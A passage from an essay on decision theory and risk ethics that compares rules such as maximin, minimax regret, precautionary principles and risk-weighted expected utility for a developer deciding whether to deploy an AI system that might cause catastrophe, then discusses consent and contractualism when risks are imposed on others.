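|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1 | −99 | −99 |
| Delay a year | 0.9 | 0.9 | −99 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each kind of flaw has a probability of p/2, this table gives the same expected values as before.

### Maximin

Maximin compares only the options' worst outcomes. These are −99 for deploying, −99 for delaying and 0 for withholding, so the developer withholds.

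The best argument for maximin is that it needs no probabilities. Stefánsson lists it among the rules people might consider when they know only that a catastrophe is possible, and he thinks AI may put humanity in that position. Experts will guess at the chance of extinction, but he doubts it is prudent to base decisions on their exact figures.

The best argument against maximin is that it ignores almost everything people do know. A developer following it would still withhold if p were one in a trillion, or if success were worth a million units instead of one. Maximin also ranks deploying and delaying equally, because both can end in catastrophe, so it gives no weight to a year's work that prevents half of all catastrophes. If a rival might release a similar system when the developer holds back, withholding can also lead to −99. All three options then tie, and the rule gives no guidance.

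### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, a rule that also takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any option would have produced in that state. The rule selects the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

| | No flaw | Fixable flaw | Unfixable flaw | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
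| Deploy now | 0 | 99.9 | 99 | 99.9 |
| Delay a year | 0.1 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Withhold | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | **1** |

Under minimax regret, the developer again withholds, but the size of the benefit now matters. If deploying and withholding were the only options, the developer would deploy whenever the gain from success was greater than the loss from catastrophe. The expected-value rule gives the same answer if success and catastrophe are assumed to be equally likely, which nobody in the example believes.

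Minimax regret has a stranger defect, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the developer could also build a far more ambitious system, worth 200 if there is no flaw and −300 if there is either kind. The best available outcome in the state with no flaw is now 200, so the regret there is 199 for deploying the original system, 199.1 for delaying it and 200 for withholding it. The ambitious system's maximum regret is 300.9. The option with the smallest maximum regret is now to deploy the original system, at 199, so the developer switches from withholding it to deploying it.

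A defender can reply that giving up a chance of 200 is a real loss once the chance exists. But that loss is nearly the same for each of the three original options, and the developer learns nothing new from it about the danger of the system it is about to release.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is more familiar from environmental law than from decision theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for it is that decision-makers have often ignored early warnings, and serious damage has resulted. A loose version, such as "better safe than sorry", is too vague to settle the deployment decision in the worked example. A precise version must state how much damage is at stake, how much evidence of the threat is enough, and what to do about it.

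The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a version in 2006, using conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin. The decision-maker should follow maximin if four things are true:

- There are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the decision-maker can't accept.
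- The threats under consideration are realistic.

A developer whose advisers' estimates range from 0.1% to 5% could plausibly claim that it has no reliable probability, and a loss of 99 may well be unacceptable. Whether it should withhold the system under Gardiner's principle then depends mostly on how much people care about the gain. If the system would make office work slightly faster, people probably care little about the gain, and the developer should withhold it. If the system might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people, as Bostrom supposes, those people care a great deal about the gain, and the principle doesn't apply.

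This version avoids the worst results of maximin by excluding cases where caution would mean giving up too much. But deciding which cases to exclude requires judging whether the potential gain is large enough to matter, and the expected-value rule also requires a judgement about benefits.

Daniel Steel, whose lexicographic rule for catastrophes came up earlier, developed another version of the precautionary principle in a 2014 book. He adds two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution among those that meet the consistency requirement.

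Suppose a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, and p, the risk from deploying now, is 1.5%. Deploying now is unacceptable, but a year's delay would lower the risk to 0.75%. Delaying and withholding both keep the risk below 1%, and delaying gives up less, so the developer delays. If p were 5%, the risk after a delay would still be 2.5%, so the developer would withhold the system. If p were 0.5%, the developer could deploy at once, though the expected-value rule would require a delay. A precautionary rule with a threshold can therefore be less cautious than the expected-value rule, even though it was meant to be more cautious.

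Steel requires consistency in response to the common complaint that precaution can forbid both acting and abstaining. Suppose that if the developer withholds its system, a rival will release one with a 3% risk. Withholding then also leads to an unacceptable threat. The developer can't apply the 1% standard to deploying but not to withholding. It has to find another precaution, such as an agreement with the rival, or use a different standard. Steel's requirement exposes the conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that any available option will meet the standard.

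Rendall tries to limit the problem by asking how well people understand the route to disaster. He defends the German philosopher Hans Jonas's "imperative of responsibility", which gives well-grounded possibilities of disaster priority over equally well-grounded hopes. He thinks the imperative should cover only a few apocalyptic threats, including runaway climate change and thermonuclear war, because few policies have a well-understood route to catastrophe.

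He also argues that an expected-value calculation can itself support this rule. If the loss is large enough, a full calculation would count against almost every apocalyptic gamble, and a ban would stop people from taking such gambles lightly. The argument is strongest for decision-makers who are likely to misjudge the exceptions. It is weaker if abstaining is dangerous too, because a simple ban then prevents them from weighing the risks of acting against those of abstaining.

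Peterson argued in 2006 that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably apply to decisions that may have fatal outcomes, because none satisfies all the conditions he thought any rational rule should meet. Defenders replied that the principle was meant for cases without probabilities, or for values that people can't measure on one scale. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extended Peterson's impossibility results to those cases. Defenders can still reject one of his conditions, but they can no longer avoid the results just by pointing out that the probabilities are unknown.

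### Kavka and Lackey on nuclear deterrence

The philosopher Gregory Kavka designed a rule for choices in which every option could end in disaster. He had in mind a Cold War superpower deciding whether to keep its nuclear weapons. Keeping them carried a smaller chance of a worse disaster, nuclear war, while giving them up carried a greater chance of a lesser one, domination by its rival.

Kavka thought that neither maximin nor the expected-value rule could plausibly settle this choice. Under maximin, only the gravest disaster counts, however likely domination becomes. The expected-value rule requires numerical probabilities. According to Seager's *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* (1984), Kavka believed that people had some idea of how the probabilities compared under the two policies but no reliable figure for the chance of nuclear war.

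Under Kavka's disaster-avoidance principle, the decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. This requires knowing which option is more likely to lead to disaster, but not how much more likely. In the original deployment example, the chance of disaster is p for deploying, p/2 for delaying and zero for withholding, so the developer withholds. If withholding would lead a rival to release a system with a 3% risk, and deploying at a 2% risk would prevent that, the developer deploys.

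Douglas Lackey thought a utilitarian could do the expected-value calculation. In *Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985), he recalls his earlier argument that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence would then save lives on balance only if it made nuclear war at least 15 times less likely. He didn't believe it did, so he concluded that utilitarianism condemned deterrence.

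Illustrative probabilities show how the two approaches can conflict:

| | Chance of disaster | Deaths, relative to a one-sided attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | 2% | 15 | 0.30 |
| Disarm | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |

Kavka's principle favours keeping the weapons, because a 2% chance of disaster is lower than a 20% chance. Lackey's calculation favours disarming, because disarming leads to fewer expected deaths. Lackey also needs less information than a full expected-value calculation usually requires. He can be unsure whether the chance of war under deterrence is 2% or 0.2%, as long as he is confident that disarming would multiply that chance by less than 15.

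It is hard to see why a decision-maker who knows that one disaster would be 15 times worse than the other should ignore that fact. Kavka's principle is more convincing when the disasters are about equally bad, or when all anyone can say about their probabilities is which is higher. But Lackey's figures include only deaths in a nuclear attack, while Kavka also counts domination without an attack as a disaster. Someone who thinks domination is nearly as bad as war will not accept the factor of 15.

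The two also disagreed about how much risk deterrence could justify. Lackey held that retaliation would be so terrible that a government must be nearly certain its threat will succeed. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), replied that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the deterred attack would be, so less than near certainty may be enough. He did not reject expected utilities where they are reliable, but he thought that even where they are unreliable, extremely large differences between the possible outcomes can still override other moral considerations.

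Disaster avoidance also requires choosing how far ahead to look. Suppose deterrence carries a 0.2% yearly risk of nuclear war for as long as it lasts, while disarming carries a one-time 20% risk of disaster in the first few years. The risk under deterrence is about 10% over 50 years, so the principle favours keeping the weapons, but it rises to about 63% over 500 years, so the principle then favours disarming.

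In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, Rendall (2007) uses this kind of reasoning against people who think deterrence makes war very unlikely. At a 1% yearly risk, which he considers a reasonable guess for the Cold War, the chance of nuclear war passes 50% after 69 years. Each generation enjoys the protection until deterrence fails, and later generations suffer the consequences. The physicist Richard Garwin pointed out that if the 1% yearly risk fell by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time would stay below 5%. Rendall considers such a steady decline optimistic. Even if everyone agrees on this year's risk, a short-term policy and a long-term one can differ.

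### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak keeps the probabilities and desirabilities but adds the decision-maker's attitude to risk. She represents this attitude with a function r, which turns each probability into a weight and rises smoothly from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

To value an option, the decision-maker starts with the desirability of its worst outcome. For each step up to the next-better outcome, they add the improvement in desirability multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected desirability. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less.

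*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the idea with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under the expected-value rule, she should choose the second reserve, where the expected number is 50. With r(x) = x², that gamble is worth (0.5)² × 100 = 25, so she takes the certain 49. She does so because she gives more weight to the possibility of seeing nothing, not because she values later birds less.

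For the worked deployment, the same function gives:

Deploy now: −99 + (1 − p)² × 100

Delay: −99 + (1 − p/2)² × 99.9

If the developer deploys now, catastrophe gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², which is almost exactly double its probability p when p is small. The developer therefore switches from deploying to delaying at a probability of about 0.1% instead of 0.2%, and from delaying to withholding at about 0.9% instead of 1.8%.

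| Adviser's p | Deploy now | Delay a year | Withhold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Practically a tie |
| 1% | −0.99 | −0.10 | **0** | Withhold |
| 5% | −8.75 | −4.03 | **0** | Withhold |

A developer that followed the expected-value rule and believed the adviser who said 1% would have delayed deployment. A risk-averse developer would have withheld the system, even if it agreed with the first developer about the probability and size of the loss.

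The best argument for Buchak's theory is that people with the same beliefs and values can reasonably disagree about how far a good chance of success makes up for a small chance of ruin. The theory can also accommodate the preferences many people have among Allais's lotteries, which are for L₂ over L₁ and L₃ over L₄. No assignment of utilities gives both preferences under expected utility theory, but Buchak's theory gives both if, for example, utility is proportional to money and r(x) = x^1.3.

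The main objection is that risk-weighting breaks the sure-thing principle. Suppose p is 0.4% and the developer uses r(x) = x². Deploying is worth 0.20, which is better than withholding. Now suppose the developer must first commit itself to deploying if a regulator approves, and the regulator has a 50% chance of refusing. A refusal would leave everyone where they are, at zero. The commitment then has a 0.2% chance of ending in catastrophe, a 50% chance of changing nothing and a 49.8% chance of success. Its value is:

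−99 + (0.998)² × 99 + (0.498)² × 1 ≈ −0.15

The developer therefore declines to commit itself, even though it would deploy if it knew the regulator would approve. Its decision depends on the possibility that the regulator will refuse, in which case the commitment makes no difference.

A defender can reply that the chance of refusal does matter, because it makes success less likely and so leaves less to offset a possible catastrophe. This explains the developer's preference, but once the regulator approved, the developer would still want to deploy. It must therefore either resist deploying at that point or expect to depart from its original plan.

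### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Buchak's theory has a surprising implication for longtermists, who think that protecting humanity's long-run future should be a top global priority. Pettigrew applies it to a donor who judges outcomes by the total happiness they contain, minus the suffering. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life. His model has these futures, shown with the weights they get if r(x) = x²:

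| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

Suppose a donation would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raise the other probabilities in proportion. Under the expected-value rule, the donation is worth about a billion happy years of life, because a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

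Risk-weighting reverses this. The miserable future gets about 2,000 times as much weight as the happy one, although it is less likely. Making the long futures more probable then does more harm than good by the donor's own standard, so the donor should prefer a charity that works to bring about a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew finds the same result with less risk aversion, when r(x) is x raised to a power only slightly above 1.5.

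Pettigrew then argues that the conclusion may apply even to donors who don't mind risk. In his example, a mountaineer must decide for a roped party of eight whether to attempt a dangerous section. The climbers agree on the chance of injury and the value of reaching the summit, but three would turn back because they are more averse to risk. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. If choices for other people should give extra weight to the cautious among them, a donor acting for humanity shouldn't rely on their own attitude to risk.

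Pettigrew remains agnostic and doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He says many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or the view that only outcomes matter. Others will see it as a reason to reject risk-weighting, but hastening extinction can also be the best choice under the expected-value rule if the miserable future is likely enough.

The result is sensitive to Pettigrew's illustrative probabilities. With r(x) = x², the donor should give to preventing extinction after all if the long miserable future is 20 times less likely than Pettigrew supposes. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of one in 10 million from one in 200 million.

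The effect of risk-weighting on a developer's decision depends on the worst outcome the developer considers. If that outcome is extinction, risk-weighting makes the developer more reluctant to endanger humanity. If the developer also considers a future of lasting misery, and ranks it as worse than extinction, risk-weighting gives most of the extra weight to that future, so greater risk aversion does not necessarily lead to more effort to prevent extinction.

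### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Buchak's formula still requires a single value of p. A developer that takes all three of its advisers seriously has an imprecise probability, a range from 0.1% to 5%, and each option then has a range of expected values:

| | At p = 0.1% | At p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.90 | −4.00 |
| Delay a year | 0.85 | −1.60 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule that selects the option with the best worst-case expectation. The rule calculates each option's expectation using the least favorable probability in the range, whereas maximin considers only the worst outcome. Here the developer withholds, because withholding has a worst-case expectation of 0, which is better than −1.60 or −4.00. If the range ran from 0.1% to 1.5%, delaying would have a worst-case expectation of 0.15, and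 the developer would delay.

This rule gives a definite answer without requiring a known value of p, and it protects the developer if the most pessimistic estimate it takes seriously is correct. But the answer depends entirely on that estimate. One adviser who moves the top of the range from 1.5% to 5% can change the decision, even if everyone else thinks 5% is very unlikely to be right.

Stefánsson suggests that the rule may be too cautious, and describes an alternative that takes a weighted average of the best and worst expectations, with more weight on the worst for a more pessimistic decision-maker. In this example, the developer should withhold the system if the worst expectation gets more than about 35% of the weight, delay if it gets between about 2% and 35%, and deploy only if it gets less than about 2%. The developer must choose how pessimistic to be, and the evidence about the system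 doesn't determine that choice.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, which allows any option that has the highest expected value at some probability in the range. Each of the three options is best at some probability between 0.1% and 5%, so the developer may choose any of them.

Peter Walley's rule excludes an option only if one other option is better throughout the range. It gives the same result here, but in other cases it can permit more options than Levi's rule. If a year's delay removed only a twentieth of the risk, for example, delaying would not be the best option at any value of p, so Levi's rule would exclude it. Walley's would still permit it, because delaying is better than withholding when p is low and better than deploying when p is high.

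Seamus Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, discusses both rules and argues that people shouldn't expect rationality always to pick out one course of action, because under severe uncertainty it may only be able to rule some options out. This seems to fit a developer whose evidence supports anything from 0.1% to 5%. But if all three options are permissible, the developer can choose whichever suits its commercial interests and correctly say that the rule allowed it.

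Permission under Levi's rule is therefore a weak defence of a deployment, because it shows only that deploying is best at some probability in the developer's range. At 5%, which is in the same range, deploying is the worst of the three options, 2.4 units worse than delaying and 4 units worse than withholding.

### Robustness and keeping options open

In robust decision-making, analysts start from the same uncertainty but look for a plan that does acceptably well across many models, instead of the best plan according to one. They run each plan through many combinations of assumptions, identify those in which it fails badly, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again in the same way. Bradley warns that optimising with probabilities that may be faulty does not guarantee success, which is a reason to work this way.

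None of the options in the worked deployment example does well across the whole range of p. If p is 5%, deploying falls 4 units short of the best option and delaying falls 1.6 short. Withholding never falls more than 0.90 short, but it gives up nearly all of the benefit if the system is safe. In a robust analysis, one would check whether some other plan could avoid both the large shortfalls and the lost benefit.

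The developer could delay for a year without promising to deploy afterwards. In the original delay option, it releases the system whatever it finds. Suppose the year's work reveals which adviser was right, and the developer releases the system only if the news is good. Releasing after the delay is worth 0.85 if p is 0.1% and 0.40 if p is 1%. If p is 5%, the developer withholds the system and gets 0. For any p from 0.1% to 5%, a developer that learned the true value would fall at most 0.05 short of the best original option.

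An expected-value calculation can support the same plan. If the developer thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, the average risk is about 2%.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | −1.03 |
| Delay, then deploy regardless | −0.12 |
| Withhold for good | 0 |
| Delay, then decide | **0.42** |

Option value is the advantage of being able to decide later, after learning more. Deploying a dangerous system may be impossible to undo, but a developer that withholds one this year can usually release it later. Valuing that option does not require any special aversion to catastrophe. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about developments that irreversibly damage the environment.

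Stefánsson distinguishes two ways of using this idea. People can postpone even formulating the decision until they know more, or they can decide now and attach value to options that leave room to change course. A developer might take the second approach by releasing a system to a small group first, provided that release can't itself cause the catastrophe.

Keeping options open is less useful if the developer learns nothing during the year, or if a rival releases a dangerous system in the meantime. A strict follower of maximin would still reject the flexible plan, because even a system that passes every test could cause a catastrophe. The plan also requires the developer to act on bad news. If commercial pressure would make the developer deploy regardless of what it learned, the plan amounts to the original delay, worth −0.12, and withholding is better.

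## Who may accept such a risk on behalf of others?

A decision-maker can use the expected-value rule or one of its rivals to choose a gamble, but these rules don't determine whether the decision-maker may impose it on people who did not choose it. A climber can reasonably accept a 1% risk of death to reach a summit, but has no right to force a stranger to take the same risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk.

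### Surgery on people who have not agreed

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery leaves out the difference between accepting a risk for oneself and imposing it on others. In his example, the patient's decision depends on their tolerance for risk, how much they value later years, how much better they would feel after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon may turn up. The patient can weigh all this and say no. Launching superintelligence is more like operating on a whole ward at once, where the operation will either cure everyone or kill everyone, and some patients are much less ill than others.

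Bostrom's own go/no-go formula shows how far their interests can diverge. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, it gives:

| Years left without a launch | Highest acceptable risk | Gain or loss from a launch at 40% risk, in discounted years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | +11.8 |
| 40 | 44% | +1.4 |
| 60 | 34% | −1.9 |

At a 40% risk, the launch is good for someone with the average 40 years left to live and very good for someone with 10, but bad for someone with 60. A surgeon could not justify operating on a reluctant young patient by saying that the operation would benefit the average person on the ward.

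A defender can fairly reply that a calculation of people's interests may inform a decision without settling who should make it. But then the analogy shows only that the operation may be worth having, not that the surgeon may start it.

Medicine also has a stricter standard than the one behind Bostrom's averages. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, Hansson (2004) distinguishes the collectivist weighing of conventional risk analysis, which accepts an option if total benefits outweigh total risks, from the individualist weighing of clinical medicine, which requires each person's benefits to outweigh that same person's risks. Hansson thinks the two fields inherited their standards from habit and social relations without much explicit argument, so medicine's standard isn't automatically the right one for technology. But anyone who relies on the comparison with surgery has to explain why medicine's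 standard shouldn't apply to technology too.

Asking everyone for consent does not work either because, as Häggström points out, if each person had a veto, one refusal could block any large project. Without a veto, the procedure would not be informed consent, because in Hansson's words it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström instead wants democratic consent, which he thinks would require elections fought mainly over AI risk and voters who understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree.

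If 60% of the world's population agreed to the risk, about 3.2 billion people would still face it without having accepted it, and future generations would have had no vote. Democracies often bind minorities in this way, but the losing side can usually hope to reverse the decision later, which would be impossible after an extinction.

Delaying a launch can also harm people who did not choose the delay. Someone with a fatal disease may want the launch that a majority rejects, and Bostrom would count their death as a harm of waiting. Many people, though not utilitarians, think killing someone is morally different from failing to develop a technology that might have saved them. If they are right, a healthy person's objection to a launch is stronger than a sick person's objection to a delay, even when both stand to lose the same number of years.

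Warning people about a risk is different from getting their agreement. The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share-sale prospectus that advanced AI could pose such risks. Investors who dislike the risk can decline to buy the shares, but they and everyone else would still be exposed to it.

### A positive total with people who only lose

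For a utilitarian, imposing the risk is justified if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Consent matters only through its effects, since people who feel used may become frightened or stop trusting institutions. American regulators weigh proposed rules similarly. Phillips-Robins explains that a regulation passes a benefit-cost analysis only if its benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose a deployment gives each of 1,000 people a 1% chance of losing 100 units, an expected loss of 1 unit per person.

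| Group | People | Benefit to each | Expected loss to each | Net result for each | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, who decide | 10 | 21 | 1 | +20 | +200 |
| Customers | 890 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +890 |
| Everyone else | 100 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −100 |

The total is +990, so the deployment passes the collectivist test. It fails the individualist test because 100 people bear the risk and get nothing for it. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a method for finding such people. The analyst identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Here the 100 people exposed neither benefit nor decide, while the people who decide gain the most.

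The owners could pay each of the 100 people 1.5 units. Everyone would then expect to gain, and each owner would still be 5 units better off. The total would stay at 990, so a utilitarian who looks only at the total has no reason to insist on the payment. If the feared loss is a catastrophe, the owners would have to pay in advance, because afterwards there might be nobody left to make or receive the payment.

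The economist John Harsanyi defended using the total. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society before they know which position they will occupy, with an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, such a person has a 1% chance of being an owner, an 89% chance of being a customer and a 10% chance of being one of the others. They expect to gain 0.99, so they accept. John Rawls imagined a similar choice but gave people no probabilities, and argued that they would try to make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls's people would reject this deployment unless the owners paid compensation.

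The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) objects that neither version helps much with actual risks, because people already know a lot about their position. For example, one of the 100 can reply to Harsanyi that they never had any chance of being an owner.

The entry also describes a choice between giving one person a 90% chance of being killed and giving each of 100 people a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the expected-utility criterion favours concentrating the risk on one person. Many people would find it fairer to spread it.

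### Contractualism before and after the event

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, explains why concentrating the danger seems wrong. On this view, an act is right if the agent can justify it to every person it affects. Each person's complaint counts separately, so the agent may not add up many small benefits to outweigh one person's large loss. A contractualist would save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

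Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

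Ex ante contractualists judge each vaccine by the prospects it gives each child before the outcome is known. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. The risky vaccine therefore gives every child better prospects, and whoever chooses it can justify the choice to each of them, including those who later die, as in their interest at the time.

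Ex post contractualists judge a choice by the complaints people will have once the results are known. The risky vaccine is practically certain to kill at least one child, and will kill about 1,000. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so on this view the safe vaccine is the right choice, even though it leaves a million children disabled.

Ex ante contractualism seems more sensible here, but Rüger argues that it makes permissibility depend too much on ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, leaving those hostages disfigured with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, both kinds of contractualist would save that person. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each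 hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Shooting at it then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the strong boxes, so the ex ante view lets the villain kill. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that permissible.

Ex ante contractualism has a different weakness when a risk falls on everyone. Suppose a deployment gives each of eight billion people a one in a million chance of dying. For someone with 40 years left, this shortens life expectancy by about 21 minutes. An ex ante contractualist should accept the deployment if everyone gets a benefit worth more than that, such as slightly more useful software.

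On the ex ante view, only each person's prospects matter, and these are the same whether the risks are independent or shared. If each person's one-in-a-million risk of death is independent, about 8,000 people will die. If the risk is shared, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone will die, and otherwise nobody will.

The ex post view does distinguish the two cases but, surprisingly, it makes the independent risks harder to justify. Those risks are practically certain to kill somebody, and that person's complaint is enough to rule out the deployment. A shared risk will almost certainly have no victims, and a contractualist must discount the complaints against it by how unlikely they are to arise. Otherwise, even the remotest danger to a bystander would make it wrong to cure someone's migraine. After this discount, the strongest complaint against a one in a million chance of extinction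 is about a millionth as strong as the complaint against independent risks expected to kill 8,000 people.

Neither version gives extinction special importance, because both compare complaints one at a time, and extinction is no worse for any one victim than an ordinary early death. People who object to a deployment because it endangers everyone at once need another principle, such as concern for future generations.

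*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third version, which discounts complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk as people see it. On a natural reading, this solves the problem of the opaque boxes, because one hostage is in the weak box and will certainly die if the villain shoots at it. But a finished AI system may already be either safe or fatally flawed. If so, the objective risk is close to zero or close to 100%, and the developer's 1% reflects its ignorance of which. The developer therefore can't base its decision on the objective risk.

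*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also fails to explain why society owes compensation to people harmed by risky but useful activities. If the activity was justified to them beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint they have when it harms them.

### Fair shares of the benefit and a say in the decision

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a presumptive right not to have others expose them to risk. This right can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that somebody there will die. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked how small a probability of harm could be and still violate a person's rights. He saw that a fixed cut-off would be hard to defend, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

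Hansson appeals to reciprocity, arguing that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, you may expose me to the risk of your driving because I may expose you to the risk of mine, and we are both better off with cars. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits in this way. Hansson's classification of roles also covers who makes the decision.

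This explains what is wrong in the table of owners and customers, where the 100 people get nothing in exchange. It also counts against a developer that expects to gain billions from a system that endangers people who will never use it. The developer may reply that its executives would die in the same catastrophe. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they have far more to gain than most people, and everyone else still has no say. There is also little reciprocity, because very few people could deploy a superintelligence of their own.

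It is hard to decide when a system works to someone's advantage. Bostrom's formula shows that a person with 60 years left to live and one with 10 may disagree about the same launch, and each needs a probability of catastrophe to work out whether the launch is to their advantage. Hansson's principle therefore still requires an estimate of risk. It also requires a separate comparison for each person or group, and gives them a claim to take part in the decision.

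### Can experts supply the probabilities and leave the values to others?

One way to give the public a say is to have scientists estimate the probability of catastrophe and elected representatives decide how bad it would be and what risk is acceptable. Two philosophers disagreed in the 1950s about whether scientists can limit themselves to estimating probabilities.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner remarked that it would be interesting to know how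 sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

A scientist who calls a system safe enough to deploy has already assumed some figure for L in the break-even formula, so calling it safe includes a value judgement.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities and needn't accept or reject hypotheses. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both want to know whether a batch of vaccine contains live polio virus. The consequences of a mistake differ, so one verdict of "safe" can't serve both, but they can use the same probability. Likewise, an expert could, without taking sides, report a 0.5% risk of catastrophe to both the developer and the neighbour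 from the earlier example. Their break-even probabilities were 1% and 0.01%, so the developer would favour deployment and the neighbour would oppose it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and must again judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Jeffrey seems right on this point, since a person can be 70% confident of rain without having accepted any claim about their own confidence.

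Rudner's worry also applies earlier, because people make many choices before they arrive at a number. Philosophers of science use the term epistemic risk for the chance of going wrong when choosing a method, adopting a background assumption or interpreting data. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests of an AI system and find one clear failure and nine ambiguous results. If they dismiss the ambiguous results, the failure rate is 0.1%, and if they count them as failures, it is 1%. A developer that treats this rate as the risk of catastrophe and uses the values from the worked deployment should deploy at 0.1% and delay at 1%. An evaluator who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm has a reason to count the ambiguous results.

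The evaluators can publish both figures and let others choose, as Jeffrey's division of labour would require. This works for one or two important choices, but a complicated assessment involves hundreds, and the evaluators may make some of them without noticing. Experts can therefore leave the value of L to the public, but they can't guarantee that their own values had no effect on p.

Hansson separates the standards of evidence for science from those for policy. Scientists have good reason to demand strong proof before a claim enters the textbooks, but a government may need to act on weaker evidence. If tests suggest but don't prove that a new chemical is dangerous, the government may be right to restrict it even though the danger doesn't belong in a textbook yet. Similarly, an airline that suspects an engine fault delays the flight without waiting for proof.

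### Limits set in advance

Some regulators have decided how much risk is acceptable before considering a particular project. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. These goals guide the Commission's decisions, but a plant doesn't break the law merely by exceeding them.

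Britain's Health and Safety Executive published limits for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later applied the same approach to other industries, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

| Yearly risk of death to one person | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
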